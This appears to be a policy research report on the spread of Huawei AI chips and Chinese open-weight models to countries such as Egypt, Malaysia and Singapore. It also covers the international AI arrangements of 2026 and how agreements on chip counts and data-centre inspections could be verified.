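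The day after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, met what reports called a "US consortium". This was probably a different group from the State Department's. Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium* describes what seems to be the same meeting, with Heka Data and a group of American data centre developers who wanted to build a separate AI hub. No source confirms that Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft ever submitted a bid.

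### The Nvidia-based centre

Soon afterwards Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt AI data centre that would use Nvidia technology. Lee's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026), published by the US-funded outlet Alhurra, presented this as an American victory. Other sources support the basic facts. The Peninsula also reported the plan to use Nvidia technology, as did *Launch of Egypt’s First National AI Factory* by Cassava Technologies, one of the companies involved.

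The details of the Egyptian data centre give less support to the headline. ITWeb Africa's *Egypt unveils major data-centre investment* lists the partners as Vodafone Business, the Egyptian industrial group Elsewedy Electric and Cassava, a pan-African technology company. None of them is American, so the American contribution is mainly the chips and the software that comes with them. The 200 megawatts and $1 billion are long-term targets. The centre is to have 20 megawatts in its first three years and attract about $200 million of foreign investment in its first phase.

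This centre is a commercial project to provide computing to many users, and nothing links it to the tender that Huawei bid for, which would equip the state, including its military. Egypt could therefore go ahead with both, or award the tender to another supplier. It had not chosen a supplier just before Xi's visit and does not appear to have announced one since, so it would be wrong to say that Huawei lost.

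Later in September the communications ministry was also preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing, skills and support for start-ups, according to Whitehead's *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (2026). The memorandum is another sign that Egypt does not want to rely on Huawei alone, though it is not an order for chips. Hamzawy describes Egypt as diversifying its technology and military partners without tying itself to either superpower, unlike in the 1950s and 1960s, when it was Moscow's main ally in the Middle East.

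Egypt received far more American attention in the weeks after Huawei's bid became public, though the Vodafone and Cassava project was probably under discussion well before August.

### Malaysia's second look at Huawei

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was "leaning toward" Huawei's chips for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The state-linked phone company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the country. Malaysia had signed nothing, and *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that it had not announced a decision and that the number of chips was unclear. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national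 AI project* was therefore premature in calling this the first known case of a foreign government opting for Chinese AI chips over American ones.

This was nevertheless a more serious prospect than the 2025 project, because it had a budget, a large company to run it, and interest from the government itself. Malaysia was considering the 910C, one of the models named in the American guidance. Stan notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* (2026) that no government has yet openly defied that guidance. If Malaysia went ahead, Washington would have to decide whether to punish a country where American companies are building some of their largest Asian data centres.

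Malaysian buyers generally did not need an American licence for AI chips in September 2026, so a lack of access to Nvidia's chips does not explain their turn to Huawei. But they had reason to expect restrictions, because the Commerce Department had drafted a licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025. It imposed one on both countries in November 2026. A government planning a ten-year system might want a supplier that Washington could not cut off. It might also think that Huawei's chips were good enough for its ministries and cost less. The project's stated aim of controlling national data does not show which reason led to the choice, since a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips would also keep the data in the country.

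The chips Huawei offered also show that its supply had improved. In mid-2025 it would not export the 910C. A year later it was apparently willing to sell the 910C to Malaysia and the newer 950 series to Egypt, even though the 950 was still in limited production.

### Renting computing to foreigners

The first Ascend system known to serve foreign customers is in China. In November 2026 a cluster of 950DT chips, the more powerful type in the 950 series, opened in the southern port of Shantou. Huawei and several other Chinese companies built it for about 1 billion yuan, or $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry, a Chinese company, operates it.

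The cluster is next to a station where China Telecom's submarine cables come ashore, which shortens the route for foreign data. Its business model is "token export", in which a customer in Jakarta or Nairobi would send a question to Shantou and pay for the answer. AI companies usually charge by the number of tokens, or pieces of text (often parts of words), that a model reads or writes. The cluster is evidence of a working supply, but ServerNews gives no figures for customers or use that would show foreign demand.

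On 30 November Huawei Cloud also opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers, two months after its launch in China. The service is for large-scale work, including training models. Huawei claimed that it could keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a fault within 10 minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Such reliability matters because a training run uses many chips at once, and the failure of one can interrupt the rest.

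TechNode does not give the location of the chips behind this service. Most of them are probably in China, where Huawei had only recently begun to deploy the 950 series and where the company and its partners had just built the Shantou cluster specifically to serve foreign customers. But the phrase "brings to overseas markets" could mean that Huawei has installed them in its foreign cloud regions. It could have put some of its own chips in a data centre in Singapore or Cairo without selling them to anyone, and an outsider might not notice. The location matters because a service run from China sends the customer's data abroad, whereas a local one would be the first known deployment of these chips in a third country.

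Renting could spread Chinese computing much faster than selling chips, because a customer needs only an account. It would also make customers less dependent on their supplier, since a company that buys tokens from Shantou can often switch by changing a few lines of software. But an Egyptian ministry that had connected its cameras and population register to Ascend machines would have to rebuild much of the system to switch, as Azzam warned.

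### How small the offers were

According to Stan's article on the Egyptian bid, the 2,008 chips Huawei offered are roughly as capable as "a few hundred" top Nvidia chips for training. If that means 200 to 500, one Nvidia chip matches about 4 to 10 of Huawei's. The 35,000 GB300 chips that the United States approved for G42 and HUMAIN in November 2025 would then provide 70 to 175 times as much computing power as Huawei offered Egypt, or twice that if the 35,000 limit applies to each company separately.

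The picture is similar for two other projects. HUMAIN was to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips in the first phase of a reported 2025 deal (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Egypt's own Nvidia-based centre could hold up to about 10,000 chips in its first 20 megawatts, based on the Middle East Institute's estimate that a gigawatt can power 500,000 chips. This is an upper limit because the centre will presumably contain ordinary servers too.

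| Project | Nvidia chips, or rough equivalent | Compared with the Egyptian bid |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's bid in Egypt | 200–500 | 1 |
| Egypt's Nvidia-based centre, first 20 megawatts | up to 10,000 | up to 20–50 times |
| HUMAIN, first phase as reported in 2025 | 18,000 | 36–90 times |
| Gulf authorisation of November 2025 | 35,000 | 70–175 times |

None of these figures describes delivered chips, and the ratios are approximate. Bloomberg's comparison may refer to a newer Nvidia chip than the GB300, in which case Huawei's bid would equal somewhat more GB300s. Huawei's chips also compare better with Nvidia's at running models than at training them.

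Two thousand Ascend chips would be too few to make Egypt an important AI developer, but Azzam thought the Egyptian centre could support medium-sized government and business uses. Recognising faces and number plates takes far less computing than training a leading model, so even a system this small might make Egypt's police dependent on Huawei.

### Why Huawei had so few chips to sell

In 2025 a senior Trump administration official estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year, when demand in China exceeded a million. The estimate left out 2.9 million 910B dies, the pieces of silicon that contain the chips' processing circuits, which Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. To become usable chips, the dies still needed packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has also restricted. The stockpile could still have allowed Huawei to assemble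 more chips than the official estimated.

An order like Egypt's would have taken about 1 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2025, so the company could have filled it without greatly reducing supply in China, but it could not have replaced Nvidia in the Gulf. At 4 to 10 Ascend chips for each Nvidia chip, matching the 35,000 GB300s would have taken 140,000 to 350,000 chips, or 70 to 175 per cent of that output. The real number would probably have been higher, because the ratio comes from a bid mostly of newer chips than Huawei was making in 2025.

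Huawei's output has probably grown since then. By September 2026 DeepSeek was planning to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews. That is four-fifths of the number Huawei was thought able to make in all of 2025, and about 80 times the number Egypt would get. The plan does not prove that Huawei can deliver the chips, but DeepSeek is unlikely to have made it if Huawei's production had not increased.

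Huawei is still far behind. Its site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the site has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for such sites but lacks chips, and Huawei's best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

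The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei's gap with Nvidia is virtually impossible to close, because even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's. It concludes that the United States should keep its export controls. If Washington let Nvidia sell China three million H200 chips in 2026, Chinese companies would have more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028, and could use some of it to build rival data centres abroad.

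Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said in November 2026 that the new American limits on remote access would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of alternative Chinese chips.

Through the end of 2026, the shortage of Ascend chips seems to have slowed their spread more than American restrictions on third countries sped it up. Huawei made small offers, often of older models, and American restrictions on chipmaking equipment were a major reason. The remote access rule may prolong the shortage abroad for a time, since Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia will want more of Huawei's at home. But Huawei went from withholding the 910C in 2025 to offering the 950 series in 2026, so forecasts based on its 2025 production may already be too low.

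## Chinese open-weight models in third countries, 2025 to 2026

Huawei has offered foreign buyers at most a few thousand AI chips at a time, but anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, and supply never runs short because another copy costs almost nothing. By March 2026, developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

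### Why models travel more easily than chips

A model's weights are a file of numbers, and their main physical requirement is memory. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, so a version of Singapore's national model can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is much larger, with 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). With the same compression it would need about 1.5 terabytes, which means a very large server or several linked ones. But models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track.

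The model file can also run on more than one make of chip. DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so both models worked on American hardware from the start. A ministry can therefore use a Chinese model without buying Huawei's Ascend chips or taking on the legal risk that comes with them.

### How a ministry adopts a model, and what dependence remains

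A ministry first chooses a model and checks its licence. DeepSeek released its flagship under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially. After downloading the model, the ministry can adapt it by training it further on a large body of local text or by fine-tuning it on example questions with good answers. It tests the result in its own languages and adds safety training if the developer has not done enough. Finally, it loads the model into a serving program, which handles requests from many users at once, and connects it to the ministry's documents and applications. The ministry can run the model on its own servers or in a rented cloud.

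Many projects that use open models stall before they reach production. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27 per cent named the cost of computing as a challenge, 26 per cent security or compliance, and 24 per cent maintenance. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has little reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

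Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot switch it off or raise its price. People who use a Chinese company's own online service lack this protection. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which did not affect anyone running the weights independently.

The ministry still depends on someone to release a better model later. In November 2026 Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights (The Business Times, *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*, 2026). A month earlier the Chinese government had proposed restricting exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026). Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, but the proposal was only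 a draft. If the supply of Chinese weights stopped, a ministry could keep its old model or move to an American one, reusing its local training data but repeating the training and testing.

### How much people abroad use them

Downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face overtook those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times and American models 723 million times. Lambert and Brand sort about 1,500 models by the location of the developer's headquarters, so their figures do not show how many downloads came from outside China. The figures also do not measure the number of users, because Hugging Face counts every request for a model's file, including those from automated software tests. A bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers is counted once. Downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope, are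 not included.

New adaptations of existing models are a better sign of interest, because making one takes work. The share built on Chinese models rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. This measure doesn't show where the developers live either.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, records use rather than downloads. Chinese models handled 72.7 per cent of the text that leading open models processed there in January 2026, up from 2.8 per cent 14 months earlier. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek overtook Google in August as the company whose models received the most requests, and seven of the ten busiest models were Chinese and open-weight. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models and prices, and its figures exclude people who use the ChatGPT app.

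The best regional evidence covers DeepSeek's chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. It also estimates that use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. DeepSeek had little success in Europe and North America, and almost none in Israel and South Korea, where people already had alternatives they liked.

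Microsoft's measure of AI use covers 147 economies and is based on anonymous data from its own products, adjusted for each country's access to devices and for use on phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, 2025). The estimates are probably weakest where few people own a Windows computer, which includes much of Africa. They would also largely miss companies that run DeepSeek's weights on their own servers. Microsoft sells competing services and has some interest in drawing attention to a Chinese rival, although this seems unlikely to distort the ranking of countries. The figures are also a year old. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts AI use in the Global South at 15.4 per cent of working-age people but does not update DeepSeek's shares.

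Belarus, Cuba and Russia are the clearest case in AI of a rival's technology spreading because customers were denied the alternative. American services face restrictions there, and people turned to a free Chinese one. The market is small, however. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes that Belarus and Cuba both had low AI use overall.

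Most African countries face no such restrictions, so price and distribution probably matter more there. DeepSeek's chatbot doesn't require a credit card, and in many places where it was popular, it was also the default on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Huawei and other companies also promoted it through African telecom services. Huawei's older phone and network business seems to have helped another Chinese company's model spread, even though few of Huawei's own newer products spread.

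Scientific papers give a very different impression from downloads. For Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, a classifier searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, the estimated shares were:

| Authors' affiliations | Chinese open-weight models | Other open-weight models |
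|---|---|---|
| Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Researchers with no link to China were therefore about twice as likely to choose another open model as a Chinese one. Qwen was by far the most popular Chinese family. DeepSeek appeared in 3 per cent of all single-family papers, and Kimi in 19 of 16,125. Papers appear months after the work they describe, so they understate the use of newer models such as Kimi K3, and scientists may choose differently from ministries. But Dunivin separates users by location, and the results suggest that a good part of the download totals comes from China.

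### Singapore's national model

Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, a family of models meant to handle South-East Asian languages better than foreign models do. In November 2025 its developer, AI Singapore, switched the models' base from Meta's models to Qwen, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

The main version started from Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The partners trained it further on about 100 billion tokens of regional text in Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and then on 8 million question-and-answer pairs, as Featherless AI's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* describes. Alibaba provided technical support for the training, and AI Singapore supplied regional data and ran the evaluation. The regional text came to less than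 0.3 per cent of what Alibaba had used, which shows how much training a country avoids by starting from someone else's model.

The project mixes Chinese and American technology at almost every stage. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*, AI Singapore's page for a smaller version, does not list the training chips, but its sample instructions for running the model use a setting that normally refers to Nvidia chips. AI Singapore also used GPT-4.1, from the American company OpenAI, to judge the model's conversations. The smaller version carries an MIT licence and a warning that nobody has aligned it for safety, so a ministry that adopted it would have to do that work itself. It had about 10,000 downloads in a month, a modest number for a regional model.

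Singapore could freely use Meta's models and had been doing so, which means denial does not explain its choice. Leslie Teo, who leads AI Singapore's product work, told Computer Weekly that the partnership would help make AI "open, affordable and locally relevant". In June 2026 the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that countries should choose AI for what it can do, not where it comes from, according to AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026).

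### Whether chip denial led Chinese firms to release weights

Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to release the weights within days, which would let outsiders run the model on their own machines (Krywko 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). American chip controls may thus have reduced the revenue Moonshot would lose by giving the model away, since it was already turning away paying customers whom other companies could then serve.

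In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues counted "forks", the copies developers make of a software project in order to change it, around major American policy events. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project associated with China, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 per project associated with the United States. The response was strongest around controls on advanced chips.

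This is evidence of an association, mainly on the demand side. Developers who fear losing access to foreign technology have a reason to copy open software, but their forks do not show why Alibaba or DeepSeek released a model. Chinese policy had also favoured openness for years. The "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open innovation in 2015, seven years before the broad chip controls.

Companies with plenty of chips have also released weights, including Meta with Llama and Google with Gemma, so a chip shortage isn't the only reason to do so. A newcomer can use free weights to attract developers, who then build tools and adaptations around its models. Alibaba can also hope that some of them will rent its cloud services. Indonesia's GoTo has moved half of its infrastructure to Alibaba's cloud, although nothing suggests that a free model was the reason. Chinese companies have an additional motive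 abroad, because a customer who doesn't trust them with its data can run the model on its own servers.

Low prices explain some of the early appeal of Chinese open-weight models, but less of the appeal of recent releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on Moonshot's own service. That is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

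Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship model's weights in November 2026, as American chip controls were tightening, is hard to reconcile with the theory that denying Chinese firms chips leads them to release open models. The Chinese government had begun to worry about models that could help hackers, and that concern may have outweighed the shortage of chips. Denial probably strengthened a strategy that Chinese firms already had commercial reasons to follow. It may have mattered most for Moonshot, which didn't have enough computing power to meet customer demand.

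### The gap to closed models and the American response

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by taking an open model's score on a combined index and finding the first day that a publicly available closed model matched it. These are the lags on the day each model's weights came out:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
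| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of about four months since January 2026.

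Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Closed laboratories may also have better, unreleased models. Three months is therefore probably a low estimate, but even a ten-month lag would matter little to an office that wants to translate letters or summarise files. Such an office has more reason to care about hardware. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader on a common index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below.

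American companies have begun to compete harder for these users. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and needs roughly a third of the memory that Kimi K3.1 Pro does, which may partly offset Ergo's lag. Lambert and Brand also found that the larger GPT-OSS model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super were getting 17 to 20 times the downloads they would expect for a successful model of that size. The Chinese lead is therefore less secure among large models than in total downloads, many of which are of Qwen's small models.

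At home, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies in October 2026 to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that Beijing strongly opposed the order. According to Mozilla, Washington had considered banning open-weight models that summer but decided against it.

### Mixed systems and the idea of two spheres

The combination of a Chinese model and American tools, as in Singapore, is probably common, because Nvidia's chips dominate abroad and Qwen is easy to download. The use of American models over Chinese equipment is likely common too. Huawei equipment carries much of Africa's mobile traffic, and DeepSeek is more popular there than elsewhere but still seems to have well under half the market, so many Africans must be using American chatbots over Huawei networks.

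These mixtures considerably weaken the idea of two closed spheres. A country that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips needs Washington's permission, or at least its tolerance, to expand its data centres, and needs Chinese companies only for the next free model. It could replace the model in months, but replacing the chips would be much harder. It therefore depends mainly on the United States, and its use of a Chinese model is not enough to place it in a Chinese sphere.

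Belarus and Cuba come closer to belonging to such a sphere, since about half of their chatbot users rely on a service that a Chinese company runs and could withdraw, largely because American services were unavailable. Elsewhere, countries can combine American chips with Chinese models only as long as both governments allow it. The United States could require buyers of its chips to avoid Chinese models, and China could block the export of its best weights, as its October draft would partly do. A country that uses both would then have to choose, and for now most would find it easier to give up the Chinese model than the American chips.

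## Whether shared rules could reach states that use separate AI stacks

As of December 2026, a Malaysian company that runs a Chinese model on American chips must follow Malaysian law and American export rules, and China's draft restrictions may soon limit which models it can download. But Washington and Beijing have no shared rule on what the company may do with the chips or the model.

Export controls are national laws, even when governments coordinate them. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was founded in 1996. Its 42 members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each government decides whether to grant a licence. Changes to the lists need every member's consent, so Russia, which is a member, can block them. China is not a member, and neither are Malaysia, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where Huawei has offered AI chips.

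### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments and the United Nations launched or proposed four international arrangements on AI in the second half of 2026. None of them yet provides for inspections of chips or data centres:

| Arrangement | United States | China | Any checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | Not a member | Founder | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Yes | Yes | None; each side reports its own incidents |
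| Paris Call, November | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside tests of models, "where appropriate" |
| UN Secretary-General's proposal, November | Undecided | Undecided | Independent oversight, not yet designed |

In September, the US and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, and neither limits what a country may build or sell. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system for such incidents a few days earlier, in talks that left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

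By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Third countries also have no obvious place in the channel. If a Chinese model running on Nvidia chips in Cairo caused a serious incident, it is unclear which government would report it.

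China's own project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more joined soon afterwards. By November, China counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved ratification on 6 November. The agreement takes effect after three countries ratify it.

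According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement covers only civilian AI. It sets up a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, but no inspectorate. The organisation is meant to coordinate members' rules and technical standards and to match supply with demand among them. The Council can create further bodies, so it could add inspectors later, but an organisation that helps Chinese companies find customers may not want to police those customers.

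Membership in WAICO does not reliably show whose technology a country uses. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are members, and also three of the five countries for which the United States introduced chip licences in November. Malaysia hosts some of the largest American data centres in Asia. Belarus and Cuba, where DeepSeek is especially popular, are also members, but Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were not among the 37 members that SESEC listed.

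The Paris Call comes closest to including checks. The developers that signed it promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Participants will also publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) names nine governments, including those of France, Japan and Britain, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six governments and ten companies. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither list includes a Chinese company or a maker of AI chips.

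Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, did sign the Paris Call. But the Call only asks developers to be able to shut down operations "within their control", which excludes models that others have downloaded. It acknowledges that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models but sets no rule about this.

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). This is only a request so far, but it is the only one of the four initiatives that could in time become a shared compliance regime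 that includes nearly every country. Magliveras, writing three months earlier, saw no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI.

### Counting chips and confirming where they are

Under any agreement about large-scale computing, inspectors must confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state claims, and that the state has no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out ways to do both. It covers only uses of thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly so that inspectors would leave smaller users alone.

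The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in declared, monitored sites. Huawei's bid in Egypt would be far above the cluster limit but near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues consider.

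Inspectors would start by counting the chips made at the factory, then match the maker's shipments against the buyers' receipts to check that every chip shipped was also recorded as received. They would also have to see the broken chips, because a chip that a company has written off as scrap could be in use somewhere else. Nvidia's chips are comparatively easy to count because few companies make their silicon and memory.

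A second supplier adds a second set of factories, and outsiders' estimates of those factories' output are too rough to use. The American estimate for 2025 left out a stockpile of dies. At two dies per chip, as in the 910C, Huawei could have turned that stockpile into about 1.45 million chips, seven times the estimate, if it had found enough memory.

China would therefore have to disclose its factories' output, the share of chips that fail, and its stocks of dies and memory. Washington could use the same figures to judge how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them. China would have good reason to refuse unless the deal also covered the controls, and the two governments kept the controls out of September's talks.

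An agreement that counted only one supplier's chips would also leave a gap like the one in the early nuclear guidelines, which did not cover plants a buyer had built itself. A state with both Nvidia and Ascend chips could open its Nvidia racks to inspectors and train a model on the Ascend chips at another site. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover every AI chip in the country, whoever made it.

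Inspectors can confirm a chip's location by timing its replies. A server in Cairo sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip 8,000 kilometres away in southern China would need at least 53 milliseconds to answer. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server.

This works only if the key stays secret. Anyone who copies the key from the chip can have a cheap computer in Cairo answer in its place while the chip is elsewhere. Huawei would need to put suitable keys in its chips, and China would have to let foreign experts examine how the chips protect them. Each side already distrusts such features in the other's hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied.

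The location of a chip does not reveal who is using it. An Egyptian company that rents Ascend computing from Shantou has no AI chips in Egypt, so an agreement would also have to require the operator in Shantou to identify its foreign customers. The American remote access rule calls for hosts to provide similar information about their Chinese customers, and Beijing would have to accept the same duty for Chinese hosts.

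### Inspecting data centres and checking what they run

At a declared data centre, inspectors could compare the machines' serial numbers with the maker's records. Undeclared sites are harder to check. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less reliable supplement to other methods, and images work best for very large sites. Huawei's 2,008 chips for Egypt would need about 4 megawatts if they drew as much power as Nvidia's. That is a fifth of the power of the first phase of Egypt's Nvidia-based centre, and a site that small could easily be mistaken for an ordinary government data centre.

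Huawei's sales and maintenance records would help inspectors find such sites, since its engineers usually know where the machines are. But China would have to reveal which foreign ministries, police forces and armies had bought them, probably against the buyers' wishes. The centre that Huawei proposed in Egypt would serve the military, among others, and a government may well keep inspectors out of a military data centre even if it lets them into a commercial one. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear inspections.

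Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for, preferably without seeing the model, the data or the code. The RAND researchers propose six largely independent ways to do this, three technical and three that rely on people.

One technical method uses security features inside the chips, which could make a chip run only approved software and record its work for confidential analysis. This could ultimately give the most precise results, but Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among its severe security problems. If all the chips were American, only China would have to trust a rival's chips, but with two suppliers both sides have to.

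Inspectors could check for hidden circuits by scanning a finished chip and comparing it with the design files. Huawei would have to hand over the design of its most valuable product, and the US government would have to persuade Nvidia to do the same. Factory records might also help US officials prove that the making of Ascend chips violated export controls, as they already presume. An agreement would probably need some protection against this, such as a promise not to use inspection data in export cases.

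The other two technical methods use equipment outside the chips. Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Inspectors would check whether the data and power readings match the work the operator has declared. Both governments could vet the devices and attach some versions to existing machines, so this approach better suits a world with two suppliers.

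Inspectors would still need Huawei's help to judge whether a power reading is normal, because they need accurate specifications to know how much electricity a given job should use on an Ascend chip. They might also rerun a sample of the job on a trusted cluster and compare the results. But different makes of chip can round numbers slightly differently, so a rerun on Nvidia chips might not match an honestly reported Ascend job. Inspectors would need their own Ascend machines and the software to run them.

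The remaining three methods are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. They work in much the same way whichever company made the chips, and governments could use them with relatively little preparation. How well they would work is uncertain. A large training run needs many skilled people, any of whom might talk, but a small police data centre may need only a few. An engineer who reports such a centre in an authoritarian state also takes a serious risk.

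In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought that states determined to cheat could probably evade technical verification methods until researchers had improved them substantially. They were more optimistic about the long run, and had found a plausible solution to every problem they identified. So the United States and China could start with a modest agreement and improve verification later, but they could not yet rely on chips and sensors to enforce a strict one.

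### What Huawei's Egyptian cluster could train

Some laws use the number of operations used to train a model as a rough measure of how dangerous it might be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶. These laws impose duties on developers, whereas MIRI's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations.

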